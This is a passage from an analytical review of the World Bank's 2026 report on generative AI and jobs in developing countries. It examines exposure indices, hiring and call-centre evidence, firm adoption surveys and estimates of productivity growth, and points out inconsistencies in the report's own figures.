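In the example, lowering the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.2 would make drivers count as exposed. The exposed share would rise from 20 to 30 percent in the agrarian economy and from 50 to 60 percent in the office economy, even though AI would be no more capable.

The real figures are just as sensitive to the cutoff. The World Bank team's cutoff classes roughly 109 of the 436 occupations, about a quarter, as exposed. A 2024 study by Cazzaniga and colleagues used the median occupation as its cutoff, which classes half of all occupations as exposed, and reported higher shares of exposed jobs. The World Bank team found that its own index gives similar shares with a median cutoff. Much of the disagreement between published estimates therefore comes from the choice of cutoff. A median cutoff is also arbitrary, because it would class half of all occupations as exposed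 to any technology, however weak.

Researchers agree more on how occupations rank than on where to set the cutoff. The World Bank team compared the ILO's index with four measures by other researchers and found correlations between 0.65 and 0.85, where 1 means perfect agreement. The team notes, however, that most such measures are built in similar ways, so they may share the same errors. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a review of twelve studies in which the scores for automation risk varied widely with the data and methods. Most of those studies relied on American job descriptions. Polish job descriptions are better for this purpose, but Poland is also a high-income country.

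Exposure estimates also depend on the employment data used. Using surveys of workers, Gmyrek and colleagues put total exposure at about 15 percent of jobs in low-income countries. The ILO's global model, which uses the same index, gives 11 percent. For high-income countries the two estimates are closer, at 32 and 34 percent.

The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* (2026) offers some evidence for the scores, reporting that indices of this kind correlate with actual use of AI across occupations. It also reports that use has barely begun in low-income countries, which are left out of part of the analysis for lack of data. The scores have therefore been tested least in the countries where they are most doubtful. Ayala (2026), in a review also titled *Disruption Without Dividend?*, reran the background paper's code for the World Bank and reproduced every exhibit, which confirms the calculations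 but doesn't test whether the scores are accurate.

### The different figures in the foreword

In the foreword to the World Bank report, Gill writes that AI could automate "less than a tenth" of jobs in developing economies and "more than a third" in high-income ones. The first figure is consistent with 4.5 percent, though imprecise, but the second conflicts with 14.2 percent, which is about one job in seven.

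He may have confused automation with total exposure. UN News (2025), covering the 2025 index, reported that 34 percent of jobs in high-income countries, more than a third, were in exposed occupations. But that figure includes jobs that AI would only assist with. The matching figures are 11 percent for low-income countries, 20 percent for lower-middle-income countries and 25 percent for upper-middle-income countries, all above a tenth. A consistent comparison would be 4.5 against 14.2 percent for automation, or about a fifth against a third for total exposure.

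Gill also writes that AI would enhance one in six jobs in developing economies, only slightly less than in rich ones, which fits the report's figures of 16.2 and 18.7 percent. But if AI could also automate more than a third of jobs in rich countries, it would affect over half of them in total, and the report's figure is 33 percent. The foreword's ratio between rich and developing countries is about right, but its figure for automation in rich countries is more than twice the report's.

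### From exposure to risk

Jobs that are exposed to AI will not necessarily be lost. World Development Report 2026 explains the link between exposure and job losses in chapter 4, using a standard model of the labour market. When AI takes over a task, employers need fewer people for it. But the product also becomes cheaper to make, so customers may buy more of it and firms may need more staff for the remaining tasks. AI can also create new tasks. The number of jobs can rise or fall depending on which of these effects is strongest, and an exposure index doesn't measure any of them.

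By the same reasoning, augmentation isn't always good for workers. If AI lets each bookkeeper handle 20 percent more accounts and the number of accounts stays the same, a firm needs a sixth fewer bookkeepers. Gill's phrase "enhanced rather than replaced" is therefore too strong. It may be accurate for nurses and teachers in developing countries, where the need for their work far exceeds the supply, if someone pays for that work.

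#### The same job title can mean different work

Gmyrek and colleagues used surveys of workers' skills from 46 countries to check whether people in the same occupation do the same tasks. They found that workers in developing countries do far fewer non-routine analytical tasks, such as solving unfamiliar problems, even in occupations that the index classes as highly exposed. In a chart in chapter 1 of the World Bank report, computing professionals outside the rich countries also do less analysis and more routine manual work than those in rich countries, which the team takes as a sign of missing skills.

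A score based on Polish job descriptions therefore probably exaggerates what generative AI can do for workers in poorer countries. Gmyrek and colleagues describe analytical tasks as the main target for augmentation, so correcting for this may lower the 16.2 percent estimate for augmentation more than the 4.5 percent estimate for automation. In a note to its figures, the World Bank team mentions only the opposite bias, that the estimates may understate how much AI can help workers because they leave out new tasks. Both biases are plausible, and nobody has shown which is larger.

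#### Poor access blocks more of the benefit than of the harm

Gmyrek and colleagues found that bad internet connections protect workers from AI less than they keep them from using it. People in jobs open to automation mostly work in offices and tend to be online, even in low-income countries, while many of the people whom AI could help are offline. The researchers conclude that developing countries may feel the disruption sooner than the gains in productivity.

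Their earlier study of Latin America found that nearly half of the jobs there that AI could augment could not benefit from it because the workers had no basic digital technology at work. If the same were true of all developing countries, the share of jobs that AI could augment would fall from 16.2 percent to about 8 percent, while the share it could automate would stay close to 4.5 percent. AI could then augment 1.8 jobs for each one it could automate, down from 3.6. That is still a better balance than in rich countries, but much less favorable than the foreword suggests. Latin America is around the middle of the world range for internet access, so the loss is probably greater in the poorest countries.

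Small AI on basic phones could reach some of these workers, but it can do little for an office worker or nurse whose records are on paper.

Differences in the kinds of jobs people do explain only part of why poor countries use AI so little. Internet users in high-income countries are about 35 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, but the World Bank team estimates that job exposure to AI is only about three times as high. The team attributes the rest of the gap to firms and people in poorer countries being less ready to use AI productively.

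#### The exposed jobs are often the good ones

The 4.5 percent also matters more than its size suggests. Gmyrek and colleagues point out that office jobs make up a disproportionate share of the good skilled jobs in poorer countries. In today's rich countries, clerical work gave many people a route to secure employment and helped women enter the workforce. If AI does this work before poorer countries have created many such jobs, their workers may never get that route. The researchers compare this to premature deindustrialization, in which countries lose factory jobs before they become rich. An index of existing jobs leaves out jobs that would otherwise have appeared later. Evidence on hiring since ChatGPT's release already suggests some losses in exposed white-collar work.

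### If AI spreads to manual work

Exposure to AI is low in developing countries mainly because so many people there do manual work, which generative AI can't do. The prevalence of manual work is also why incomes are low. Exposure would rise as people moved from farms to offices, or if AI became able to do physical tasks.

The World Bank team modelled both possibilities for 2035, using employment data from 48 countries. It ranked occupations by their current exposure and assumed that a fixed share of the unexposed ones becomes exposed every year. After *t* years, the exposed share of occupations is

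1 − (1 − *E*) × (1 − *r*)*ᵗ*

where *E* is the share exposed at the start, about a quarter, and *r* is the yearly rate. With the team's moderate rate of 2.5 percent, about 42 percent of occupations are exposed after ten years. With its advanced rate of 10 percent, which stands for breakthroughs in robots and other physical AI, the share is about 74 percent. The effect on jobs in developing countries is smaller, because so many people work in the least exposed occupations:

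| Scenario for 2035 | Share of jobs exposed in developing countries |
|---|---|
| Moderate progress | 25% |
| Moderate progress, with a shift towards the jobs of rich countries | Just above 30% |
| Advanced progress, including manual tasks | Over 50% |

The scenarios start with about a sixth of jobs exposed, which is lower than the 20.7 percent in the overview. The team considers moderate progress the most likely scenario. In that case, most workers in developing countries would still be in unexposed jobs in 2035, and the gap in exposure with rich countries would widen.

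These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the team chose the yearly rates and didn't derive them from what robots can do. The ranking is also a poor guide to physical work, since it comes from scores for generative AI. In the model, an occupation with a little paperwork becomes exposed before one with none. But a robot might take over packing boxes, which involves almost no writing, long before it could do the work of a plumber who also writes invoices.

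The advanced scenario depends on robots that can respond to real-world conditions, which World Development Report 2026 describes in chapter 1 as AI's next frontier. Such robots may affect manufacturing before agriculture, because a production line handles the same parts repeatedly, while a small farm has uneven ground, changing weather and plants that vary in appearance. Better factory robots would therefore do little to raise exposure in countries where most people farm.

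World Development Report 2026 argues that the speed of adoption will matter more than technical progress. In its fastest scenarios, the share of people in developing countries who use AI rises almost twentyfold by 2035, while the share of jobs that AI can do or assist with rises only fourfold. This comparison is misleading because the two shares start from very different levels. The share of jobs starts at a sixth, so it can't grow more than sixfold, even if AI becomes able to do or assist with all of them. Local adoption also matters less for workers who compete with AI used elsewhere.

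Even when a robot can do the work, a factory owner who pays low wages saves less by replacing a worker, so robots will probably spread later in poor countries than in rich ones. This gives some protection to workers there, but not to those who make goods for export. If robots make it cheaper to produce electronics or clothing in Europe or the United States, companies may stop ordering these goods from abroad, and workers in countries such as Viet Nam could lose their jobs.

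## Jobs lost and gained so far, and the future of outsourced office work

Developing countries appear to have lost few jobs overall to generative AI since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The losses are mainly in the office work that educated young people there hope to get. This evidence comes mostly from counts of online job advertisements, which researchers can track month by month, whereas exposure scores describe only what AI might do to jobs.

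### What the job advertisements show

The broadest evidence comes from *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026), a background paper that Jingyun Huang and colleagues wrote for the World Bank report. They tracked job advertisements from 2021 to 2025 in 84 economies, half of them high-income, and estimated how ChatGPT's release affected demand for roles that AI can easily take over. The World Bank team estimates that demand fell strongly in high-income countries. In the others, the estimated fall was much smaller and not statistically significant, so demand there may not have fallen at all.

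The team's explanation is that firms in poorer countries use AI less and so replace fewer people with it. The team also warns that the data don't fully represent developing countries, and that losses could be larger in particular industries or grow later. Online job advertisements probably miss most hiring in places where people find work through relatives or work for themselves.

Studies of single regions do find losses:

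| Region | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Asia, all firms | Advertisements from 196,202 firms, 2020–2025 | 1.6% fewer advertisements where AI exposure is higher |
| South Asia, most exposed white-collar occupations | Monthly job listings | About 20% fewer |
| China | Advertisements, 2018–2024 | Losses mainly in entry-level, high-wage and highly educated jobs |

Both South Asian figures come from a regional report that the Bank published in October 2025. The 1.6 percent is the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles of AI exposure. It is not the total fall in hiring, although the World Bank team's text reads as if it were. The 20 percent applies only to occupations that are both highly exposed to AI and easy to replace.

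Hiring slowed more at South Asian firms with international connections than at purely local ones. The team suggests that multinationals can easily move an automated task to another country, and that local firms have been slower to adopt AI.

The source of the Chinese result is unclear. The team's endnote cites a paper whose title refers to American job advertisements. The team may have meant another background paper, *Now Hiring* (2026) by Lixing Li and colleagues, which studies Chinese firms that adopted generative AI. Elsewhere, the team cites that paper as evidence of job gains, reporting that algorithm engineers have made up a notable share of Chinese advertisements that mention AI skills since 2022.

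In all before-and-after comparisons of this kind, a separate shock to software and office jobs in late 2022, such as a slump in technology hiring, would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

### Why young graduates feel it first

Employers find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, so a fall in demand affects newcomers before established staff. Newcomers also tend to start with the tasks that chatbots do best, such as summarizing documents, writing simple code or answering routine questions, while experienced colleagues handle unusual cases and know the clients. Job advertisements may exaggerate the pattern because they reflect only new hiring.

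The best evidence on AI and employment by age comes from the United States. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the Philippine economist JC Punongbayan cites a Stanford study of payroll data up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations more exposed to AI lagged behind that in less exposed ones, largely because of weaker hiring. The researchers don't claim that AI caused this. Punongbayan also cites a June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab, which found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment.

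AI can also make beginners more valuable. In one study, an AI assistant helped customer support staff solve 15 percent more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most. An employer could respond by hiring more beginners, who now cost less for the same work, or by handling the same number of calls with fewer people. The Chinese result makes the effect on jobs even harder to predict, because well-paid jobs suffered there as well.

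Small losses matter more where good jobs are scarce. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services provided only 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019. Some countries in the Middle East and North Africa have youth unemployment above 25 or 30 percent, and many of the unemployed are educated. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco had hoped to employ such people by selling services to their neighbours and beyond.

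The same small group also receives most of the benefit from AI. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) used data from the AI company Anthropic on how people in different countries use its tools, and found that a small group of professionals generated virtually all the value in developing economies. Nurses and shopkeepers there have so far gained and lost little, while junior accountants might gain or lose more.

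Simulations described on a World Bank blog suggest that, in the longer term, the share of people in high-skill services could level off or decline, as the share in manufacturing did, and workers could end up in low-skill services instead. The results depend on how widely AI spreads and whether it leads to products that people want to buy.

### How office work moved to India and the Philippines

Business process outsourcing means paying another company, often abroad, to do office work such as handling calls or processing data. It grew quickly once telephone and internet connections became cheap. Multinationals moved call centres to countries with many English speakers and low wages, and kept research and the more advanced sales work at home, according to IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?*

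Outsourced office work gave poorer countries a way to earn foreign currency without building factories. India has about 36 percent of the world market for outsourced IT and business services, and the industry employs more than four million people there. In the Philippines, outsourcing accounts for 7 to 11 percent of GDP. The wider Philippine industry, which includes IT services, had about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion in revenue in 2025. That is roughly $21,000 per worker, several times the country's income per person.

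Low use of AI in poorer countries does little to protect outsourced office workers, though it seems to have protected other workers there. A call centre agent in Manila may lose work because a bank in Ohio has bought a chatbot, even if no Philippine company uses one. This may explain why Huang and colleagues found little displacement in developing countries as a whole, while firms with foreign ties in South Asia cut back more.

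### A sharp fall on one freelance platform

The most alarming figures come from *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026), a study of a large online marketplace where clients, mostly in the United States, Australia and Britain, hire freelancers for short tasks. About 91 percent of the transactions cross a border. The data cover more than 2,700 skills from January 2022 to December 2024.

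For each skill, the researchers asked a GPT model 100 times how well generative AI could do the work, and averaged the answers. Typing, proofreading and web development scored around 9 out of 10, while genealogy scored about 3. They then compared how demand for high-scoring and low-scoring skills changed after ChatGPT's launch. For freelancers in developing countries, the estimated change in the number of contracts is

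change = *e*^(−0.608 × *x*) − 1

where *x* is the score divided by ten. At the average score of 6.5, this gives a fall of about 33 percent, close to the 34 percent that Betai and Chen report. They give these results for a skill with average exposure:

| Outcome for developing countries | Change |
|---|---|
| Contracts | −34% |
| Clients buying | −34% |
| Active freelancers | −35% |
| Jobs per freelancer | −37% |
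| Average value of a remaining contract | +41% |

The percentages compare an average skill with a hypothetical one that AI can't do at all, so they don't mean that the platform's total business shrank by a third. The effect is slightly smaller when two real skills are compared. By the same formula, contracts for typing fell about 30 percent relative to contracts for genealogy.

In their summary, Betai and Chen report that the total value of the work fell by 43 percent, but in their results table they put the fall at 53 percent. The lower figure is probably right, because multiplying the table's coefficient of −0.82 by 0.65 gives a change in logarithms of −0.53, or a fall of about 41 percent.

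Some of the exposure scores are also odd. The GPT model rated coding as one of the easiest skills to automate and COBOL, an old programming language, as one of the hardest. Some other low-scoring skills, such as MySpace, are obsolete. If demand for these obsolete skills was already disappearing, the study may understate the damage to exposed skills.

Clients seem to have given the simplest tasks to AI and kept hiring freelancers for harder ones, which paid more. Freelancers who stayed on the platform therefore had fewer but better-paid jobs, with no statistically significant change in their earnings. The most successful 1 percent increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points, while many others left the platform. Betai and Chen found no comparable loss among freelancers in developed countries. Huang and colleagues found the reverse for ordinary job advertisements.

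A freelancer's client can stop buying at any time, while a company with a call centre contract may have to wait until it expires. Changes on the platform could therefore be an early sign of what will happen to the larger industry. But call centres also provide supervision, security and reliable staffing, which may make them harder to replace than a freelancer who types documents.

### Studies that find less harm or none

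Another study of freelancers, summarized in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, found much smaller losses. Freelancers in the most exposed occupations had 2 percent fewer contracts and 5 percent lower earnings, according to The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*. Experienced, higher-earning freelancers lost the most, so beginners don't always suffer first. The effect may be smaller because this study follows workers, who can switch to other tasks, while Betai and Chen's main results follow skills. This can't fully explain the difference, because Betai and Chen also report a large fall in jobs per freelancer.

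The World Bank team cites research with mixed results. A 2021 study by Katherine Stapleton and Layla O'Kane found that AI increased the offshoring of services to developing countries by making firms more productive. But the study predates ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about software that can hold a conversation. In 2026, Paulo Bastos and Gaurav Nayyar, the report's director, found no measurable effect in American data.

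AI could also bring offshore workers new customers by removing language barriers. When eBay began translating its listings automatically, international exports on the site rose by 17.5 percent (Fortune 2026). The economist Emma Harrington told the magazine that something similar may now be happening with labour. A worker who speaks little English could serve an American client through translation software. This would help countries that have so far attracted little outsourcing, though perhaps at the expense of the Philippines and India, whose advantage has been their English.

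### Call centres since 2023

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the global number of call centre workers 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The number was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, and the latest fall was the steepest. None of the 62 earlier quarterly readings, which go back to 2009, showed a year-on-year fall.

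The decline in call centre employment began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, though the timing alone is weak evidence that chatbots caused it. In middle-income countries, call centre employment rose and fell with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT came out. Since then, it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar employment has kept growing, which a general economic slowdown can't easily explain.

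Call centre workers in these countries also rarely move up. Among those who change jobs, only 10.8 percent go into technical support, customer success, software or data work, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The Philippines seems to be an exception. Its contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of almost 4 percent, bringing the total to 1.68 million. The figure comes from the industry's own association, which also believes that AI is creating new services and kinds of jobs (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*).

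Both sets of figures can be right. Companies may be closing call centres in rich countries and sending part of the remaining work to cheaper ones, so the Philippines could gain jobs while the world total falls. The Philippine figure also covers more than call centres and stops at the end of 2025, before the steepest part of the global decline. Ammachchi (2026) reported in *The Philippine Paradox* that by July 2026, revenue from Philippine service exports was still rising but employment growth was slowing.

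The industry has also lowered its expectations for 2028, from a target of 2.5 million workers to a best case of 2.14 million. The old target would require growth of about 9.6 percent a year from the 2025 level, and the new best case about 4 percent. Punongbayan sees the cut partly as a correction of ambitious expectations, so it doesn't by itself show that AI is eliminating jobs. He also points out that the United States is considering measures to bring call centres home. Clients might postpone expansion because of these plans, and that would be hard to tell apart from an effect of AI.

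Whether growth can continue depends on how much more work clients buy as it gets cheaper. If every worker handled 15 percent more cases, as in the customer support study, the same volume of work would need 13 percent fewer people. For a workforce of 1.68 million, that would be about 220,000 fewer jobs. The head of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. If all of those savings came from needing fewer staff, the volume of work would have to grow by a third at the low end of that range, and double at the high end, to keep everyone employed.

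Punongbayan recommends moving into more specialized services, such as financial analysis, healthcare administration and the supervision of automated systems. Firms would still need people who know these fields, and beginners would have fewer simple tasks to learn from.

### The jobs that AI has added

Chapter 4 includes a chart titled "Employment in developing countries has increased in sectors with the highest AI exposure". Over about ten years, the share of workers in the least exposed quarter of sectors fell by around four percentage points. The share in the other sectors rose, with the largest increase in the most exposed ones.

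The chart mostly shows people leaving farms for shops and offices, as they do in most growing economies. That is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that generative AI creates jobs, because the data cover 2012 to 2023 and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. The sectors that were adding workers are also those where AI can now do the most, so AI could put those gains at risk.

Demand for people with AI skills is a more direct gain. The World Bank team counts both using tools such as ChatGPT at work and building AI systems as AI skills. In the first half of 2025, employers in high-income countries asked for these skills in only about 1 percent of job advertisements, but that was more than five times the share in middle-income countries. India, Argentina, Brazil and Colombia had the highest shares among middle-income countries.

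These jobs are unlikely to absorb many former call centre agents. In 2024, software developers, systems analysts and web developers accounted for 40 percent of the AI jobs advertised in developing countries. Most such jobs require advanced technical education, and employers have to pay more to fill them. The AI industry also needs people for less specialized work, including data entry, which makes up a larger share of its job advertisements in developing countries than in rich ones but is easy to automate.

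Businesses are more optimistic. In the Bank's survey of formal firms in six developing countries, few firms expected AI to reduce their own staff, and the average firm expected to employ 6 or 7 percent more people within three years because of it. Some may be planning to win customers from competitors, who would then need fewer workers. The survey also leaves out the foreign clients whose decisions matter most for outsourcing.

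### Taxes and social insurance

Governments can avoid making the problem worse by taxing labour no more heavily than the software that competes with it. Suppose a clerk earns $500 a month and the employer pays another $100 in payroll taxes, while untaxed software that does the same work costs $550 a month. The clerk is cheaper before tax, but the firm saves $50 a month by choosing the software. The clerk then loses the job, and the government loses $100 a month in tax revenue.

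Equal taxation removes only this distortion. If the software costs $50, no realistic tax cut will save the job. Lower payroll taxes could still help outsourcing firms compete by reducing the price foreign clients pay. A tax on software would help them less, since the Philippines can't tax a chatbot that an American bank uses in the United States. Neither measure would directly affect the self-employed, who make up more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

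Wider social insurance would help people who lose their jobs. World Development Report 2026 has a short essay on upgrading social safety nets for this purpose, and one of its charts shows how few people in developing countries have social insurance. Cutting payroll taxes can conflict with this goal, because those taxes often pay for social insurance. A government that cuts them has to find the money elsewhere, for instance from general taxes.

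Insurance that depends on past contributions also doesn't cover the people AI seems to affect first. A graduate who never gets a first job has paid no contributions and usually can't claim unemployment benefit. Punongbayan proposes paid apprenticeships for these graduates and public training for jobs that employers are trying to fill. He would judge the training by whether participants find work, keep it and earn more.

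## How businesses use AI and what it could add to economic growth

AI can speed up economic growth only if businesses use it for work that matters. To find out how much they use it this way, the World Bank team surveyed about 4,200 firms in 2026: 1,355 in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, 358 in Jordan and, for comparison, 392 in the United States. The survey covered only registered firms in manufacturing, construction and services with at least five workers.

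### How many firms use AI, and for what

The figures for the six developing countries are averages in which each country counts equally:

| Firms | Chatbots, six developing countries | Chatbots, United States | Agents or automated workflows, six developing countries | Agents or automated workflows, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–19 workers | 17% | 24% | 8% | 14% |
| 20 or more workers | 27% | 51% | 14% | 42% |
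| All | 20% | 34% | 10% | 24% |

One in five firms of all sizes in the six countries uses chatbots. In the foreword, Gill gives this as the figure for small firms and writes that it is only modestly below the American share. Small American firms are about 40 percent more likely to use a chatbot than small firms in the six countries. The gap is much larger among firms with 20 or more workers, and larger still for agents and automated workflows.

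Firms in Kenya and Nigeria, the two African countries in the survey, use AI about as much as American firms do, while those in India, Jordan, Mexico and Thailand use it less. Income per person therefore explains little of the difference in AI use among these six countries. But none of the six is a low-income country, and with about 360 firms surveyed in each, a share of 20 percent would have a margin of error of at least four percentage points.

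Firms mainly use AI for simple tasks like looking up information, writing and translating, though some also use it to deal with customers, analyze data or write software. These tasks need little equipment. In the six countries, 87 percent of small firms already use messaging apps for business, although only about a quarter of their workers use a computer every day. In Nigeria, 21 percent of firms that keep their records mainly by hand use some form of AI, mostly chatbots on a phone. These firms can ask a chatbot to write an advertisement, but they can't use AI to manage their stock until they put their stock records on a computer.

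The survey leaves out most of the people the report is meant to help. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves, mainly in farming, shops and hospitality. Gill's "small firms" do not include market traders or family farms, so the data don't show how many of these people use AI for their work.

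Even the American figure is uncertain. *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), by Ayhan Kose and Kersten Stamm in the World Bank's June economic outlook, puts the share of American firms using AI at less than a fifth, while the survey found 34 percent using chatbots alone. Surveys differ in which firms they include and what they count as use, so it is safer to compare figures within one survey than between surveys.

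### What sets the users apart

Firms that use AI tend to be better managed, export more, and have recently introduced new products or spent money on research. The World Bank team measured management by whether a firm sets targets, checks whether it meets them and rewards good performance. The team writes that firms above the median on this measure are 17 percent more likely to use AI, but according to the note to its chart, the difference is 17 percentage points. That is a much larger difference, because only about a fifth of firms use chatbots.

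The team seems to make the opposite mistake about productivity, overstating its link to AI use. It writes that a 1 percent increase in a firm's labour productivity goes with a 1.2 percent increase in the likelihood of using AI. But the chart uses the logarithm of productivity, so a firm's productivity would have to be about 170 percent higher for its likelihood of using AI to be 1.2 percentage points higher. A firm that is twice as productive as another is less than one percentage point more likely to use AI. Good management is a much better predictor of AI use, although well-run firms may just be quicker to try anything new.

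Firms that don't use AI mostly cite a lack of knowledge and high costs. Two experiments suggest that knowledge is the easier problem to solve. In Czechia, a programme of training, exchange with other firms and practice with AI tools raised adoption by 26 percent. In an international experiment with start-ups, researchers told some founders how other firms had used AI successfully. Their adoption rose by 44 percent and their revenues almost doubled. These founders were in a business training programme and unusually keen to experiment, so shopkeepers may respond less.

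AI can also help businesses borrow money, even if they don't use it themselves. Lenders use it to score people who have no credit history, based on their mobile payments, phone use or online sales. In Kenya, the mobile money service M-PESA used such scores to target 18 million people without bank accounts. The method works only for people who leave digital traces, which many smallholders and informal workers don't. The World Development Report 2026 also warns that lenders could use what they know about customers to push loans on them.

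### An AI business adviser in Kenya

Businesses that use AI do not necessarily benefit from it. In an experiment that Nicholas Otis and colleagues reported in 2024, small business owners in Kenya got an AI adviser on WhatsApp. It answered questions about stock, customers and marketing, the kind of help the World Bank team hopes AI will bring to millions of small businesses.

On average, the adviser made no clear difference. But owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by roughly 15 percent, while those whose businesses had been doing badly ended up about 8 percent worse off than similar owners without the adviser. The World Bank team mentions only in chapter 4 that weaker businesses were harmed. Its overview says just that the adviser helped stronger businesses and not weaker ones.

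The difference seems to come from how owners used the advice. Successful owners asked further questions until they got suggestions that fitted their business, while struggling owners were more likely to follow generic advice even when it was unsuitable. For instance, cutting prices may help a shop with healthy margins but ruin one that barely covers its costs.

In the study of customer support, by contrast, the least experienced workers gained most from AI, but they were getting help with narrow questions that usually have known answers. A shop owner has to work out what the problem is and then judge whether the advice makes sense. Health workers in Nigeria also had difficulty telling good advice from bad. A newer model may ask more questions before it recommends anything, but its advice still depends on what the owner knows and reports about the business.

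The trial matters for growth because an economy gains little if some shops do better while their weaker competitors do worse. It also suggests that the number of AI users, which the Bank's survey measures, is a poor guide to how much AI adds to output.

### From a faster task to a more productive economy

The largest gains from AI appear in studies of single tasks. The World Bank team gives a range of 6 to 88 percent, with the highest figure for programmers. That figure comes from a survey by GitHub, which sells an AI coding tool, and is the share of developers who said they felt more productive, not the size of their gain. Among the experiments in the team's table, the largest effect is a 56 percent saving in time on a programming task. In another experiment, people finished simple writing tasks in 40 percent less time.

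The effect on a whole firm is smaller because most jobs consist of many tasks. If an employee spends a tenth of the week writing, cutting that time by 40 percent frees only 4 percent of the week. The firm must then find something useful to do with that time. Among 12,000 European firms, AI adoption raised labour productivity by an average of 4 percent between 2019 and 2024.

Evidence of AI's effect on whole economies is even weaker. *World Development Report 2026* cites a "recent study" as showing that AI made American labour productivity 2.2 percent higher in 2026 than forecasters expected in January 2020. The source is an opinion article by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson in the *Financial Times*. A comparison with a forecast from before the pandemic can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that has happened since.

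Economists therefore mostly calculate the effect instead of measuring it. The standard method comes from Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He uses a result called Hulten's theorem, according to which a cost saving raises the productivity of the whole economy in proportion to the size of the activity where it occurs. If a task accounts for 1 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, total factor productivity rises by 0.1 percent. Applied to AI, this gives

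productivity gain = share of tasks AI could affect × share of those where using it pays × average cost saving

Acemoglu's figures for the United States over ten years are roughly as follows:

1. AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, measured by their value.
2. Using AI would be profitable for about 23 percent of these, or 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. The average cost saving on them would be about 14.4 percent. Acemoglu bases this on two experiments in which AI saved an average of 27 percent of labour, which accounts for a little over half of the cost.

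The result is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66 percent over the whole decade. An economy that produces $1,000 worth of goods and services would produce $1,006.60 with the same labour and capital. Per year, the gain is less than 0.07 percentage points.

### Whether Acemoglu's inputs are too low

Other economists get much higher results, often with the same formula. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used it with inputs from a wider range of studies and got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. For the United States, the median estimate in the literature is 0.6 points a year over ten years, according to Stamm's article in the World Bank newsletter *Global Monthly* (Albert, Selcuk and Vasishtha 2026). For comparison, electricity eventually added around 0.9 points a year in Europe, and computers and the internet added about 0.5 in the United States.

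Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate disagreements about each of them add up to a large one about the result. The first row below uses Acemoglu's inputs, and the others change them for illustration:

| Inputs | Tasks affected | Share where AI pays | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| Twice as many tasks | 40% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
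| AI pays for half of the tasks | 20% | 50% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| Both, with double the saving | 40% | 50% | 28.8% | 5.8% |

Roughly doubling each input turns Acemoglu's estimate into the median one of about 0.6 points a year.

The 23 percent is the easiest input to dispute. It comes from a study of computer vision, in which a firm had to pay for a separate system for each task, such as checking the quality of ingredients in a bakery. A firm that already has a chatbot can use it for another task at almost no cost. Prices have also fallen sharply since that study. The saving per task looks dated too, because the studies behind it tested AI tools from early 2023 or before. The models of late 2026 are far more capable and can carry out long tasks on their own, which should raise all three inputs.

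However, researchers tend to choose tasks that suit AI, such as drafting a short text with a clear purpose. Acemoglu expects smaller savings on tasks where success is harder to define, and lowers his estimate to just over half a percent to account for this. Kose and Stamm point out in the World Bank's June outlook that the firms that adopt a technology first usually have the most to gain from it. In the American studies they reviewed, the share of tasks that would become more productive ranges from 5 to 15 percent. Even at 15 percent, AI would have to cut costs by 40 percent to add 0.6 percentage points a year.

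What economists call Baumol's disease also limits growth, even as AI models improve. As AI makes some services cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on things it can't make cheaper. If accounting costs almost nothing but a haircut takes as long as before, further progress in accounting adds little to growth.

The formula also leaves out AI's effect on research. Making a task cheaper raises productivity once, but faster invention raises it every year. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, who make some of the highest estimates, rely heavily on this effect. AI's progress in 2026 strengthens their argument more than any other, and makes Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year look too low as a central estimate for rich countries. That progress is weaker evidence about developing countries, where the main question is how many firms will use existing AI.

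### Why developing countries are expected to gain less

The World Bank team extended Acemoglu's method to 52 countries and found that the expected productivity gain in advanced economies is more than double that in developing ones. Lower adoption accounts for about two-thirds of the difference, and lower exposure of jobs to AI for about one-third.

An invented example shows how such a split can work. It combines adoption and profitability in one column:

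| Country | Tasks AI could affect | Share where firms use it | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 28% | 50% | 15% | 2.10% |
| Developing country | 20% | 25% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Developing country with the rich country's adoption | 20% | 50% | 15% | 1.50% |
| Developing country with the rich country's jobs | 28% | 25% | 15% | 1.05% |

The rich country gains 1.35 percentage points more than the developing one. If firms in the developing country used AI as much as those in the rich one, that alone would close 0.75 points of the gap. Having the same mix of jobs as the rich country would, by itself, close only 0.30. Closing the last 0.30 points requires both changes. If those points are split equally between the two, AI adoption accounts for two-thirds of the whole gap.

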